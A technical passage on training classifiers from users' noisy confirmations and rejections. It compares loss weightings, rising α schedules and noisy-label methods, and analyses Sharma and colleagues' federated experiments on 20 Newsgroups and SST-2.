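*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) used a likelihood of this form to train a classifier on labels from several annotators, such as radiologists judging whether a lesion is malignant. In its two-class version, each annotator has one error rate for malignant lesions and another for benign ones. Lockhart and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate how busy users were, but not to train the classifier. Applying the likelihood to confirmations and rejections of a prediction among K classes extends Raykar and colleagues' model. The results below follow from the algebra and have not been tested in experiments.

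If p rises by a small amount, P(confirmation) rises by γ + δ − 1 times that amount and P(rejection) falls equally. The slopes of the two losses are therefore

- for a confirmation, −(γ + δ − 1) / P(confirmation)
- for a rejection, +(γ + δ − 1) / P(rejection)

Multiplying these by p(1 − p), as for the direct loss, and reversing the sign gives the push on the score of the class shown. A rejection pushes harder than a confirmation by a factor of P(confirmation) / P(rejection). With the pilot's averages for 20 Newsgroups (γ = 0.79 and δ = 0.55), the pushes are:

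| p | Push from a confirmation | Push from a rejection | Ratio | Ratio if users were reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.13 | −0.16 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | +0.04 | −0.13 | 3.1 | 9 |
| 0.99 | +0.004 | −0.016 | 3.7 | 99 |

Each push equals the change in the probability that the prediction is correct once the user has reacted, an interpretation Raykar and colleagues give for their version. At p = 0.6, a confirmation raises the probability to 0.72 and a rejection lowers it to 0.36.

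Each rejection changes the score more than a confirmation does because rejections are rarer. If predictions made with 60% confidence are correct 60% of the time, 100 of them receive about 65 confirmations and 35 rejections. The confirmations raise the score by 65.4 × 0.125, and the rejections lower it by 34.6 × 0.236. Both come to about 8.2, so they cancel and the estimate stays at 60%. As the model's confidence rises, the expected share of rejections falls, so each one counts for more relative to a confirmation. But the ratio of a rejection's weight to a confirmation's never exceeds γ / (1 − γ), or 3.8 here, because users reject 21% of correct predictions however confident the model is.

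### Why a constant α cannot match this balance

If developers use the ordinary cross-entropy and direct losses on feedback from unreliable users, the model learns how often users confirm a prediction instead of how often it is right. With summed losses and α = 0.5, it would learn a probability of 76% for a class that is right 90% of the time.

A different α can correct this, but only at one level of confidence. With sums, the model learns the correct probability for a class that is right 30% of the time if α is 0.74, but α would have to be 0.56 for a class that is right 60% of the time and 0.26 for one that is right 90% of the time. The required α falls as confidence rises because the direct loss already responds very strongly when users reject confident predictions, and that response has to be reduced to allow for user errors.

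Training with the likelihood avoids this problem, but the model learns slowly from confident mistakes. Suppose an overconfident seed model gives its predictions a probability of 95% when only 59% are right. Both methods lower that probability on average, but the likelihood initially pushes it down about 13 times less strongly than the ordinary losses with α = 0.5. Developers may need to correct the seed model's overconfidence before they use it.

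### A stronger correction with the same balance

Another method without α cancels user errors by combining two losses for every reaction. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use it for right-or-wrong feedback on chatbot responses. With the pilot's averages, the corrected losses would be

- for a confirmation, 1.62 × (−log p) − 0.62 × (−log(1 − p))
- for a rejection, 2.32 × (−log(1 − p)) − 1.32 × (−log p)

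On average, these equal the losses that error-free feedback would give. The ratio between the pushes is the same as with the likelihood, 1.9 at p = 0.6 and 3.1 at p = 0.9, because any loss whose average is lowest at the true probability must balance the more frequent confirmations against the rarer rejections.

The pushes themselves are about 8 times as large as those of the likelihood at p = 0.6 and 18 times as large at p = 0.9. The loss for a confirmation also falls without limit as p approaches 1, so a flexible network can keep lowering it by memorising the feedback. The unbiased estimator for complementary labels has the same weakness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, warn that unbiased estimates from weak labels often vary widely and overfit severely.

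The coefficients have γ + δ − 1 in the denominator, as in Agarwal and Manwani's correction for Banditron, so they grow very large when feedback is close to random. With the likelihood, the gradient is multiplied by γ + δ − 1 instead, so nearly random feedback has almost no effect. The likelihood is therefore safer when users give noisy feedback.

### Error rates that vary between users and inputs

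The likelihood requires values for γ and δ, which usually cannot be estimated from the feedback alone. If users confirm 65% of a group of predictions, the model may be right 65% of the time and the users reliable, or the model may be right 60% of the time and the users like those in the pilot. Pan and colleagues make the same point about error rates that differ by input, and use a small set of correct labels to estimate those rates.

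*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes an exception. When at least three people judge each item, their answers are enough to estimate each person's error rate if everyone does better than chance and their errors are independent given the true answer. This could work for a shared inbox, but rarely for a voice assistant.

Average values of γ and δ also hide differences between users. If a user approves everything, their γ + δ − 1 is 0, so their confirmations should have no effect. With the pilot's averages, each of these confirmations would affect the classifier as much as one from a careful user. Separate values for each user would solve this, but developers rarely have enough gold-labelled predictions to estimate them well.

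Raykar and colleagues address this with a prior, which works like a set of imaginary earlier answers. Suppose each user starts with 20 imaginary mistakes and has caught 11 of them, matching the average δ of 0.55. If a user then catches 4 of 16 real mistakes, the estimate is 15/36, or 0.42, instead of 4/16, or 0.25. The imaginary answers affect the estimate less as the user gives more real ones.

Error rates that vary between inputs are harder to handle. Raykar and colleagues assume that each annotator's error rates are the same for all inputs, but admit that some radiologists are better at detecting certain kinds of lesion. Users probably find plausible mistakes the hardest to catch. Suppose the model is right about 60% of the posts it labels "autos", and users catch only 30% of the mistakes when it confuses motorcycles with cars. Users would confirm about 75% of these predictions. Under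 a likelihood with δ = 0.55, that rate would imply that the model is right 89% of the time, so training would make the model more confident in exactly the confusion that the feedback should correct.

### Weights that fade during training

The effect of any fixed weight also depends on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

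Weights matter when a model cannot fit every training label and has to favour some over others. A large network can eventually fit them all, which leaves no trade-off for the weights to influence. Byrd and Lipton also found that weights lost influence when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that weights affected image classifiers most strongly early in training.

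These experiments weighted classes rather than confirmations and rejections, but the same reasoning applies to α. Each request usually gets only one reaction, so a network can fit both kinds of feedback by memorising them. Memorisation would also be a problem when training with the likelihood, because the loss for a single confirmation is lowest at p = 1 and the loss for a single rejection is lowest at p = 0. Confirmations and rejections balance each other only while the model has to treat similar inputs alike. Developers should therefore choose the number of epochs together with α, and stop training before accuracy on true labels starts to fall.

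### When to tune α instead

Tuning α is the better choice when developers have true labels but no user reactions to the same inputs. They can train with several values of α and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on a labelled validation set. Estimating γ and δ requires inputs with both a true label and a reaction, which privacy rules may make hard to obtain.

Tuning is also preferable when user errors depend heavily on the input, because accuracy on true labels reflects harm that average error rates would miss. The same is true when the negative loss doesn't represent the probability of a rejection. Forward correction, for example, predicts which class will appear as the complementary label, so the likelihood doesn't determine how to weight that loss against the positive loss.

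The likelihood is more attractive when developers have measured γ and δ on the product's own users and found them fairly stable, especially for individual users. It can then account for both the model's confidence and the user's reliability, while a single α treats every rejection alike. Nobody has shown that this improves accuracy on real feedback, so developers should compare it with the simple mixture, starting from summed losses and α = 0.5.

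## Shifting the balance during training

Sharma and colleagues do not keep α constant. They begin with nearly all the weight on confirmations and move it towards rejections as training proceeds, following the schedule

α = 1 − p^t

where t is the epoch and p is a tuning constant between 0 and 1, not the probability of a class. A smaller p moves the weight faster. They chose p on held-out validation data but did not publish its value.

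The table shows the schedule for two plausible values. Sharma and colleagues sum both losses, so one rejection counts α / (1 − α) times as much as one confirmation.

| Epoch | α with p = 0.95 | Rejection relative to confirmation | α with p = 0.9 | Rejection relative to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 3.4 |
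| 50 | 0.92 | 12 | 0.995 | 193 |

With p = 0.95, the two signals have about the same weight per example at epoch 14. The formula has no cap, so α keeps rising towards 1 and the weight on the positive loss falls towards 0.

### When the positive loss fades out

The two-class film-review task shows the risk most clearly. With the pilot's averages, users confirm about 66% of the seed model's predictions and reject 34%. If p is 0.95, the rejections have more total weight than the confirmations from epoch 21. For a group of similar phrases with this mix of feedback, the model then minimizes its loss by predicting the opposite sentiment, even though the original prediction was right 77% of the time. By epoch 50, the loss is lowest when the model gives the original prediction a probability of 14%.

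A real network can tell many of these phrases apart, so it would not reverse all its predictions. The full system also did better than training on confirmations alone, which suggests that the choice of p and early stopping kept it from this extreme. But the formula alone does not prevent it, and a longer run with the same p could do worse than a short one.

The effect also depends on what t counts. Training lasted for up to 50 rounds of federated learning, and in each round every device trained for 5 epochs. Sharma and colleagues define t only as the current epoch in the training process, which leaves three possibilities. With p = 0.95, they lead to very different schedules:

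- If t counts the epochs within a round and restarts at 1, α never exceeds 0.23 and averages 0.14. The schedule then differs little from a small constant weight.
- If t counts rounds, α reaches 0.92 in the last round.
- If t counts all local epochs, α reaches 0.92 in round 10, and confirmations have almost no influence in the last 40 rounds.

The first option fits poorly with the paper's description of a weight that rises gradually over training. Anyone who reuses the formula has to choose p together with the unit of counting, because p = 0.95 per round gives nearly the same schedule as p = 0.99 per local epoch.

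### The Alexa study behind the schedule

The published paper credits the idea to Kim and Kim (2020), in *Pseudo Labeling and Negative Feedback Learning for Large-Scale Multi-Label Domain Classification*. Sharma and colleagues' preprint has a question mark in place of the citation. Kim and Kim use the formula 1 − 0.95^t, but not for negative feedback.

The study covers the part of Alexa that decides which application, or "domain", should handle a request. Several domains may suit the same request, for example AnimalSounds, AnimalNoises or Zookeeper for "Make an elephant sound", but each request in the logs has only one domain marked as correct. A first model, the shortlister, gives each of 2,500 domains its own probability, and a second model picks one of the top three.

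The shortlister learns from four losses:

- The ordinary loss uses the one domain known to be correct.
- The pseudo-label loss uses that domain plus up to two others that the model has repeatedly ranked above it.
- The self-distillation loss trains the model towards the probabilities from its own best earlier epoch.
- The negative loss is the direct loss for a domain that failed to handle the request.

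Kim and Kim combine them as

(1 − ramp) × ordinary loss + ramp × (pseudo-label loss + self-distillation loss) + 0.00025 × negative loss

where the ramp is 1 − 0.95^t. The weight on the negative loss stays at 0.00025 throughout. The negative loss also applies only when the failed domain ranks first, because penalising it at any rank gave worse results.

Kim and Kim take the negative feedback in this study from Alexa's replies, such as "I don't know that one", so it doesn't come from users either. They detect these replies with about 2,000 templates. Such a reply is stronger evidence that the domain failed than an interruption is, because a user may interrupt even the right song.

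They trained on 3 million requests with successful replies and 400,000 with failed ones. For the evaluation, annotators judged the models' top three suggestions on 10,000 requests. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Training signals | Shortlister | After the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Known domain only | 80.15 | 80.71 |
| With pseudo-labels | 79.70 | 80.11 |
| With negative feedback | 79.58 | 81.38 |
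| With both | 80.43 | 81.65 |
| With both and self-distillation | 80.50 | 81.69 |

Negative feedback raised the final score by 0.67 points without pseudo-labels and by 1.54 points with them. Pseudo-labels hurt when used alone but helped slightly once negative feedback could correct the wrong ones. These results support giving the negative loss a small constant weight, but provide no evidence for a rising weight, since every model with negative feedback used the same weight.

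With user feedback, the condition that the failed domain must rank first would produce a schedule closer to the reverse of Sharma and colleagues'. A retrained classifier usually starts as a copy of the deployed model, so every rejected class ranks first at the beginning. The negative loss would therefore apply to all rejections at first, then stop applying to each input once the classifier ranked another class first.

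### The original reason for the ramp

Kim and Kim took the ramp from *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016), which used it to teach a network simple rules. One rule for film reviews is that a sentence of the form "A but B" usually has the sentiment of B. At each step, the method adjusts the network's own predictions to fit the rules better. The network then learns partly from the true labels and partly from these adjusted predictions, which act as a "teacher".

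Early in training, the network's predictions are poor, and so are the teacher's. Hu, Ma and colleagues therefore start with the true labels and shift towards the teacher as it improves. In their formula, the teacher's weight is the smaller of 1 − p^t and a fixed cap. For sentiment, they used 1 − 0.95^t without an effective cap. For recognising names of people, places and organisations, they used 1 − 0.9^t with a cap of 0.9, because their rule about items in lists was unreliable. The teacher's weight reaches this cap at step 22, and from then on the true labels have a weight of 0.1.

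This design has three features that are missing when the same formula controls user feedback. First, its teacher improves during training, whereas a rejection stays as accurate or inaccurate as it was when the user gave it. Second, it caps the noisy source. Third, both of its losses cover the same inputs, which Hu, Ma and colleagues found crucial for good results. In Sharma and colleagues' data, each request has either a confirmation or a rejection, so the confirmed inputs stop affecting training once the positive loss has faded out. Kim and Kim's version avoids this because the pseudo-label loss, which gains weight, still includes the known correct domain.

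Another reason to delay the rejections does apply to user feedback. The direct loss moves most of a rejected class's probability to the model's next choices, so if those choices improve during training, a rejection helps more later than at the start. How much they improve depends on the task, and the argument does not apply when there are only two classes.

### Starting with the negative signal

*NLNL* ("Negative Learning for Noisy Labels"; Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019) uses the opposite order to train image classifiers when some of the ordinary labels are wrong. A program creates each complementary label by picking a random class other than the given label. If a photograph of a dog has the wrong label "car", ordinary training teaches the network that the dog is a car. The program might pick "bird", which would teach the network that the dog is not a bird, and that is true.

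Training has three stages of 720 epochs each:

1. Train on random complementary labels for all images, using the direct loss and a new random draw each time.
2. Continue with the same loss, but only on images for which the network gives the original label a probability above 1/K.
3. Switch to ordinary cross-entropy, but only on images for which that probability is above 0.5.

The images that do not qualify for the third stage probably have wrong labels. Kim, Yim and colleagues discard those labels and train a new network on the images that are still labelled. They then use this network to relabel the other images, and train a final network on the full set.

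On CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise, ordinary training soon reached a peak in test accuracy and then declined as the network learned the wrong labels. Negative learning kept improving. The researchers also removed individual stages and measured the accuracy of the final network:

| Stages used | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93.82% | 91.17% |
| Without stage 3 (ordinary labels) | 92.44% | 89.36% |
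| Without stage 2 (selected negative labels) | 93.41% | 72.91% |
| Stage 1 only | 87.32% | 72.53% |

The noise in this test sometimes replaced a label with the same label, so the true error rates were 27% and 45%. At the higher rate, most of the benefit came from selecting images by confidence. With that selection in place, adding ordinary labels at the end gained less than two points. The test didn't include a version with ordinary labels first and negative learning second, so it cannot show that the order matters.

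### Training on both signals at once

Two years later, some of the same researchers dropped the separate stages. *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2021) trains on both losses from the first epoch. Its method, JNPL, gives the negative loss a weight of 1 and the positive loss a constant weight of 0.01.

The balance still shifts in practice, because the positive loss covers only images that the network is confident about. An image qualifies if every class except one has a probability below 1/K. Training applies the positive loss to qualifying images only some of the time, and more often when the remaining class has a high probability. Few images qualify early in training and many do later, so the shift depends on the network's progress rather than the epoch number.

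JNPL also multiplies the negative loss by one minus the probability of the excluded class, because a randomly excluded class with a very high probability is likely to be the true one. At a probability of 95%, this reduces the push against the excluded class from 0.95 to 0.05.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Ordinary training | NLNL | JNPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random | 67.58% | 92.43% | 91.89% |
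| CIFAR-10, 60% random | 43.55% | 88.32% | 88.45% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% between similar classes | 76.37% | 89.86% | 90.72% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random | 45.64% | 66.39% | 68.11% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% random | 24.30% | 56.51% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% between similar classes | 44.55% | 45.70% | 59.51% |

JNPL matched NLNL on CIFAR-10 and beat it on CIFAR-100, with 1,000 epochs of filtering instead of 2,160. So good results don't require a separate negative-first stage, even on the problem Kim, Yim and colleagues designed it for. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because JNPL also changed both losses and the rule for selecting images.

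### Random exclusions and rejected predictions

NLNL and Sharma and colleagues' schedule seem to give contradictory advice because they use very different negative signals. In NLNL, a complementary label is wrong only if the original label is wrong and the program randomly picks the true class from the other K − 1 classes. With 30% label noise and ten classes, the probability is 0.3 × 1/9, or about 3%. That is about a tenth of the error rate of the ordinary labels, so it makes sense to use negative learning first.

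User feedback reverses this. On average in the pilot, 36% of rejections were false for 20 Newsgroups and 54% for SST-2, compared with 28% and 10% of confirmations. The advantage of random exclusions also disappears in a two-class task, where only one class can be excluded, so a wrong ordinary label always produces a wrong complementary one.

Random exclusions also provide more information than rejections. Over 720 epochs, NLNL excludes each of the nine other classes about 80 times per image, so together the exclusions identify the original label. A rejection excludes only one class, however long training lasts.

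On the other hand, a single random exclusion has a very weak effect. Kim, Yim and colleagues calculate that, in an untrained network with K classes, it raises the true class's score in proportion to 1/(K(K − 1)). This is 1/90 with ten classes and 1/9,900 with 100, which is 110 times smaller. NLNL failed to learn CIFAR-100 in the normal number of epochs until they drew 110 complementary labels per image at every step. Rejected predictions don't have this problem. If the deployed model gave its prediction a probability of 60%, the direct loss initially pushes against it with a strength of 0.60, however many classes there are.

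Later work on noisy labels has moved away from random exclusions. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning* that random exclusions rule out the true class too often when many labels are wrong. Their method starts with ordinary training, then treats the given label and the network's current top choice as candidates and all other classes as complementary labels with a constant weight. The top-ranked class is therefore never a complementary label, whereas Kim and Kim penalise a failed domain only when it ranks first.

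The source of the negative signal explains the difference. Sheng and colleagues have no independent evidence against any class, so they exclude only classes to which the network already assigns low probability. Kim and Kim use failed replies, which are good evidence that the top-ranked domain is wrong. A user's rejection lies between these cases because it is independent evidence, but weak when the user is careless and the model is usually right.

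### Which errors a network memorises late

The usual argument for changing the training method over time is that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason many methods treat examples with a small loss as correctly labelled.

The effect arises because, under cross-entropy, each label pushes on the network in proportion to how far its predicted probability is from 100%. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong, and after some training the network gives the 80 correct labels a probability of 95% and the 20 wrong ones 10%. The correct labels then push with a total strength of 80 × 0.05, or 4, and the wrong ones with 20 × 0.90, or 18. From this point on, most of the push comes from wrong labels. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*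 (2023) reports that even with losses designed to resist wrong labels, networks overfit to them if training lasts long enough.

This pattern fits false rejections well, but not false confirmations. A false confirmation labels an example with the wrong class that the deployed model predicted. If the retrained classifier starts as a copy of that model, it already assigns that class a high probability, so the label has a small loss from the first epoch and isn't memorised late. Developers therefore cannot find false confirmations by looking for examples with a large loss.

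A false rejection does fit the pattern. It trains the classifier to avoid the right class for one input, while confirmations of similar inputs train it to choose that class. As long as the classifier treats similar inputs alike, the confirmations can outweigh the false rejection. Later in training, a flexible network can learn the exception. Sharma and colleagues' schedule gives rejections their greatest weight in this late period and also removes the confirmations that could have offset the false ones.

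Fading the positive loss adds little protection against memorising false confirmations late in training, because those labels have little influence on the model by then. The risk of memorisation is therefore a reason to cap the rise in α, especially for a task like SST-2, where more than half of the rejections are false.

It supports a different kind of schedule, in which hard examples of either signal lose influence over time. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*, start from the loss

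(1 − P^q) / q

where P is the probability of the given label. With q near 0, this is cross-entropy, and with q = 1 it is simply 1 − P, which is much less sensitive to wrong labels. They raise q steadily from a low starting value, such as 0.6, to 1.5. For a label with a probability of 10%, the push on the score is 0.90 under cross-entropy but only 0.03 at q = 1.5.

On CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise that depends on the image, accuracy rose quickly early on and then fell markedly when q was held constant at 0.7 or less. Larger constants avoided the decline but kept accuracy low throughout. With Li and colleagues' full method, which also lets the network disagree with some labels late in training, accuracy rose quickly and kept improving. Changing the starting value between 0.55 and 0.65 changed accuracy by only about one point.

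*Dynamic Loss Decay based Robust Oriented Object Detection on Remote Sensing Images* (2024) applies a similar idea to aerial and satellite images. It estimates when the early learning phase ends, then gradually reduces the weight of the examples with the largest losses. Neither method separates confirmations from rejections, but developers could use the same approach on both while keeping α constant.

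### What early confirmations do to later rejections

Training mainly on confirmations at first can also make mistakes harder to correct later. If the deployed model labels both car and motorcycle posts "autos", training on the confirmed car posts makes the classifier more confident when it labels motorcycle posts "autos", which is the mistake that the rejections should correct.

With the direct loss, this is partly self-correcting, because the push against a rejected class grows with its probability. If the probability of "autos" rises from 60% to 95% during the early epochs, the push rises from 0.60 to 0.95. With JNPL's loss, the push instead falls from 0.24 to 0.05. The likelihood that allows for user errors behaves similarly. Developers who use either of these losses should therefore keep the early phase short or skip it.

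The case for an early phase is also weaker when the classifier has already trained on correctly labelled examples, as Sharma and colleagues' seed model had. A classifier that starts from random parameters has more to gain from training on the positive signal first.

### Comparisons with a constant weight

Sharma and colleagues report no comparison between their schedule and a constant α. They compare training on confirmations alone with training on both confirmations and rejections, and every run with rejections uses the schedule. The improvement could therefore come entirely from the information in the rejections.

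Tuning p could not show whether a constant α would have been better. The formula keeps α at 0 when p = 1 and at 1 when p = 0, but no value of p produces a constant α of 0.5 or a warm-up that ends there. A fair test would need separate runs with several constant weights, including one of about 0.65. This is the average α over 50 epochs with p = 0.95, so it would give each signal the same total weight as the schedule does.

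No published study from 2023 to 2026 appears to make this comparison for users' confirmations and rejections. The closest evidence comes from other problems that have two training signals or one setting that changes over time.

*From Imitation to Discrimination* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the order of positive and negative signals in reinforcement learning for language models. A model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and training makes the better-than-expected answers more likely and the others less likely. The paper's method, CAPO, uses only the better answers for the first 10% or 20% of training steps, then both kinds. Compared with using both from the start, CAPO raised the average score on seven tests by 1.7 to 4.0 points, across four training algorithms and two model sizes.

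The gain appeared in all eight comparisons, so it is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The larger model's average rose by 3.9 points with the GRPO algorithm, and more than half of that rise came from six additional correct answers on two competition tests with only 70 problems in total.

Yang and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of variance and bias. Leaving out the negative signal makes the early training steps less erratic but biased, and adding it later removes the bias. They also report that none of the gradual introductions they tried worked as well as a sudden switch, but they give no figures.

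CAPO is the best available evidence for starting with the positive signal, and it began with models that already had extensive training. But it uses both signals after the switch, so it doesn't support fading out the positive one. In CAPO, the model also writes new answers as it improves and the training process scores them, whereas user feedback is a fixed set of reactions to an older model, many of them wrong.

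*Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) compares schedules on noisy labels directly. Its method has a setting, β, that controls how readily training treats a label as ambiguous. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when β stays at 0.75 or falls from 0.75 to 0.6, averaged over three runs:

| Schedule for β | 25% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels | 75% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
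| Constant | 90.72% | 83.97% | 54.33% |
| Straight line | 91.35% | 85.16% | 35.50% |
| Cosine curve (slow start and finish) | 91.41% | 86.46% | 56.83% |

The changing schedules helped a little at the two lower noise levels. At the highest, the linear schedule scored 19 points lower than the constant, although results for the constant varied widely (standard deviation 11.7 points). The end point mattered even more than the shape. In another test with half the labels wrong, a cosine schedule ending at 0.5 reached 85.98% accuracy, while one ending at 0.3 reached 41.93%. β plays a different role from α, but this result shows that a schedule that goes too far can sharply reduce accuracy.

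*Anchor-guided Hypergraph Condensation with Dual-level Discrimination* (2026) covers a less closely related problem, shrinking a large network of linked data to a small one for training. It compares constant weights with three ways of shifting weight from a loss for broad distinctions to a loss for fine ones. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.63% with constant weights, 75.92% with a linear shift, 75.33% with a sudden switch and 76.48% with a cosine curve. The standard deviations were between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so these differences could be due to chance. The sudden switch came last here but first in CAPO, which suggests that the best schedule depends on the task.

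Schedules are also hard to compare fairly because changing the weight on a loss changes how fast the model learns from it. As α rises, each confirmation has a smaller effect, much as if developers had lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) for confirmations alone. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* found that changing the learning rate could make ordinary cross-entropy resistant to wrong labels. A schedule's apparent benefit may therefore come from slower learning late in training, which developers could get more simply by reducing the learning rate or stopping earlier.

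### A default and the signs of a bad schedule

The evidence favours a constant α as the default and a short warm-up as the first alternative to test. In practice:

1. Find the best constant α first, by tuning it on true labels.
2. Test a schedule that starts with mostly confirmations, rises to that weight over the first 10% to 20% of training, and then stays there. For a best constant of 0.5, α = min(0.5, 1 − 0.8^t) reaches the cap at epoch 4, which suits a run of 20 to 40 epochs.
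3. Keep the correctly labelled seed examples in the training data throughout, where privacy rules and the system's design allow it, so that the classifier always has some reliable ordinary labels.
4. Compare the two versions over several random starting points, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Keep the warm-up only if its advantage is larger than the variation between runs.

The cap is the most important change to Sharma and colleagues' formula. It should be lower when a larger share of the rejections is false. That share usually rises as the model improves, so developers should set the cap again after each redeployment.

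If accuracy on true labels peaks and then falls while α is still rising, either the cap on α is too high or training is too long. To find out which, developers can hold α at its value from the peak and continue training. If accuracy still falls, overlong training is the more likely cause.

Another warning sign is a classifier that stops predicting the confirmed class on held-out confirmed inputs. It should disagree with some confirmations, since 10% to 28% of those in the pilot were false, but a steady increase in disagreement late in training suggests that the positive loss has faded too far. Similarly, if the probability of the rejected class falls towards zero on rejected inputs in the training set but hardly changes on held-out ones, the classifier is memorising individual rejections.

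The schedule may also have had no real effect. With p = 0.95, a model whose best version comes from epoch 5 was trained up to that point with an α no higher than 0.23. Developers should then compare it with a model trained at a constant weight of about 0.14, the average over those five epochs, before crediting the schedule with the result.

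## What one complete system achieved, and what unreliable users did to it

Sharma and colleagues tested the whole process, from a weak seed model to a retrained classifier, with simulated users. They also varied how reliable the users were, so their results suggest roughly how much bad feedback such a system can tolerate.

### The simulated product

The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of the language model BERT. For each task, Sharma and colleagues split the training data into three parts:

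- The seed model trained on 1% of the examples. The whole 20 Newsgroups collection has about 18,000 posts, so this was at most nine posts per topic on average.
- Another 20% formed the validation set with true labels.
- The remaining 79% went to 15 simulated devices, each with one user.

The experiment then followed these steps:

1. The seed model predicts a class for every example on the devices.
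2. A program compares each prediction with the true label and draws the user's reaction at random, using γ for correct predictions and δ for wrong ones.
3. The devices and the server train the model on these reactions by federated learning, without using the true labels. Early stopping ends the training if the model stops improving.

Users react once to each example, and only to the seed model's predictions. The experiment therefore covers one cycle of feedback and retraining, and does not test whether a second would improve the classifier further.

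### Accuracy from each signal

For the noisy feedback, every user had the average γ and δ from the Mechanical Turk pilot. Self-training used no feedback, and full supervision used the true labels of all examples on the devices.

| Training data | 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 59.14% | 77.37% |
| Self-training | 60.79% | 77.26% |
| Noisy confirmations | 62.10% | 79.79% |
| Noisy confirmations and rejections | 65.01% | 85.17% |
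| Error-free confirmations | 70.44% | 83.80% |
| Error-free confirmations and rejections | 75.13% | 88.58% |
| Full supervision | 82.12% | 89.12% |

Every model that used feedback beat self-training by a statistically significant margin. Noisy feedback of both kinds closed 26% of the gap between the seed model and full supervision on 20 Newsgroups, and 66% on SST-2. Error-free feedback would have closed 70% and 95%.

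User errors reduced performance by 10.1 points on 20 Newsgroups but only 3.4 on SST-2. On SST-2, noisy confirmations and rejections together beat error-free confirmations alone, so using the rejections helped more than removing every error from the confirmations. On 20 Newsgroups, the error-free confirmations did better by more than five points.

### How labels that were 75% correct improved a model that was 77% correct

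On SST-2, training on users' labels raised accuracy to 85.17%, which is surprising because those labels were less accurate than the seed model's own predictions, and training on the predictions gained nothing. SST-2 has two classes, so rejecting one label indicates the other, and the pilot's averages imply that 74.6% of all the labels from users are correct. The seed model's predictions are correct 77.37% of the time.

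The explanation lies in where the errors fall:

| Per 1,000 phrases | Confirmed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model right (774) | 588 | 186 |
| Seed model wrong (226) | 68 | 158 |

The seed model's mistakes are systematic. Suppose it wrongly classifies phrases like "not without charm" as negative. Self-training then labels every phrase of this kind negative, so nothing in the new data corrects the mistake. With feedback, users reject 70% of these predictions, and the rejected phrases get the right label. The simulated users err at random, and a model that treats similar phrases alike learns the majority label. If γ and δ are both above one half, the majority label is correct whether or not the seed model was right.

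The table also shows why the rejections help so much even though 54% of them are false. The 186 false rejections fall on phrases that also received 588 correct confirmations, which outnumber them. The other 158 rejections are correct, and they outnumber the 68 false confirmations of the phrases they fall on. Without the rejections, those 68 wrong labels would be the only ones left for these phrases.

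The weights on the two losses can upset this balance. If one rejection counts w times as much as one confirmation, the right class keeps its majority in both groups as long as

(1 − δ) / δ < w < γ / (1 − γ)

For SST-2, w can be anywhere from 0.43 to 3.17, which includes equal weights. The rising schedule with p = 0.95 would stay within this range from epoch 7 to epoch 27. A suitable w exists whenever γ + δ is above 1, but equal weights are safe only when γ and δ are both above 0.5.

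The seed model's mistakes are harder to correct with twenty topics than with two classes. Users confirm 45% of its mistakes on 20 Newsgroups, so with equal weights and the direct loss, the model would learn a probability of 45% for the wrong topic in a group of similar posts. The remaining 55 percentage points can be split among the other 19 topics, and the right topic needs more than 45 of them to overtake the wrong one. With two classes, it would get all 55. This probably explains much of why user errors do more damage on 20 Newsgroups.

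Other experiments with BERT show the same contrast between random and systematic errors. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, replaced 70% of the labels on news articles in four classes with random wrong ones, and accuracy fell by only about 10%. Articles in each class still had the right label 30% of the time, more often than any one wrong label (23%). They also used Hausa news that a program had labelled by keyword, for instance by assigning the topic "Africa" to texts that named an African country. About half of those labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with clean labels. When training stopped, the random errors had clearly higher losses than the correct labels, but the keyword errors were much harder to distinguish.

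### Testing the explanation with other users

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine combinations of γ and δ, using a loss designed to resist wrong labels. The table adds the share of correct labels that each combination implies for SST-2.

| γ | δ | γ + δ | Correct labels, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 | Accuracy, 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 70% | 83.86% | 66.69% |
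| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 55% | 81.99% | 65.56% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 65% | 80.89% | 63.18% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 39% | 78.03% | 60.01% |
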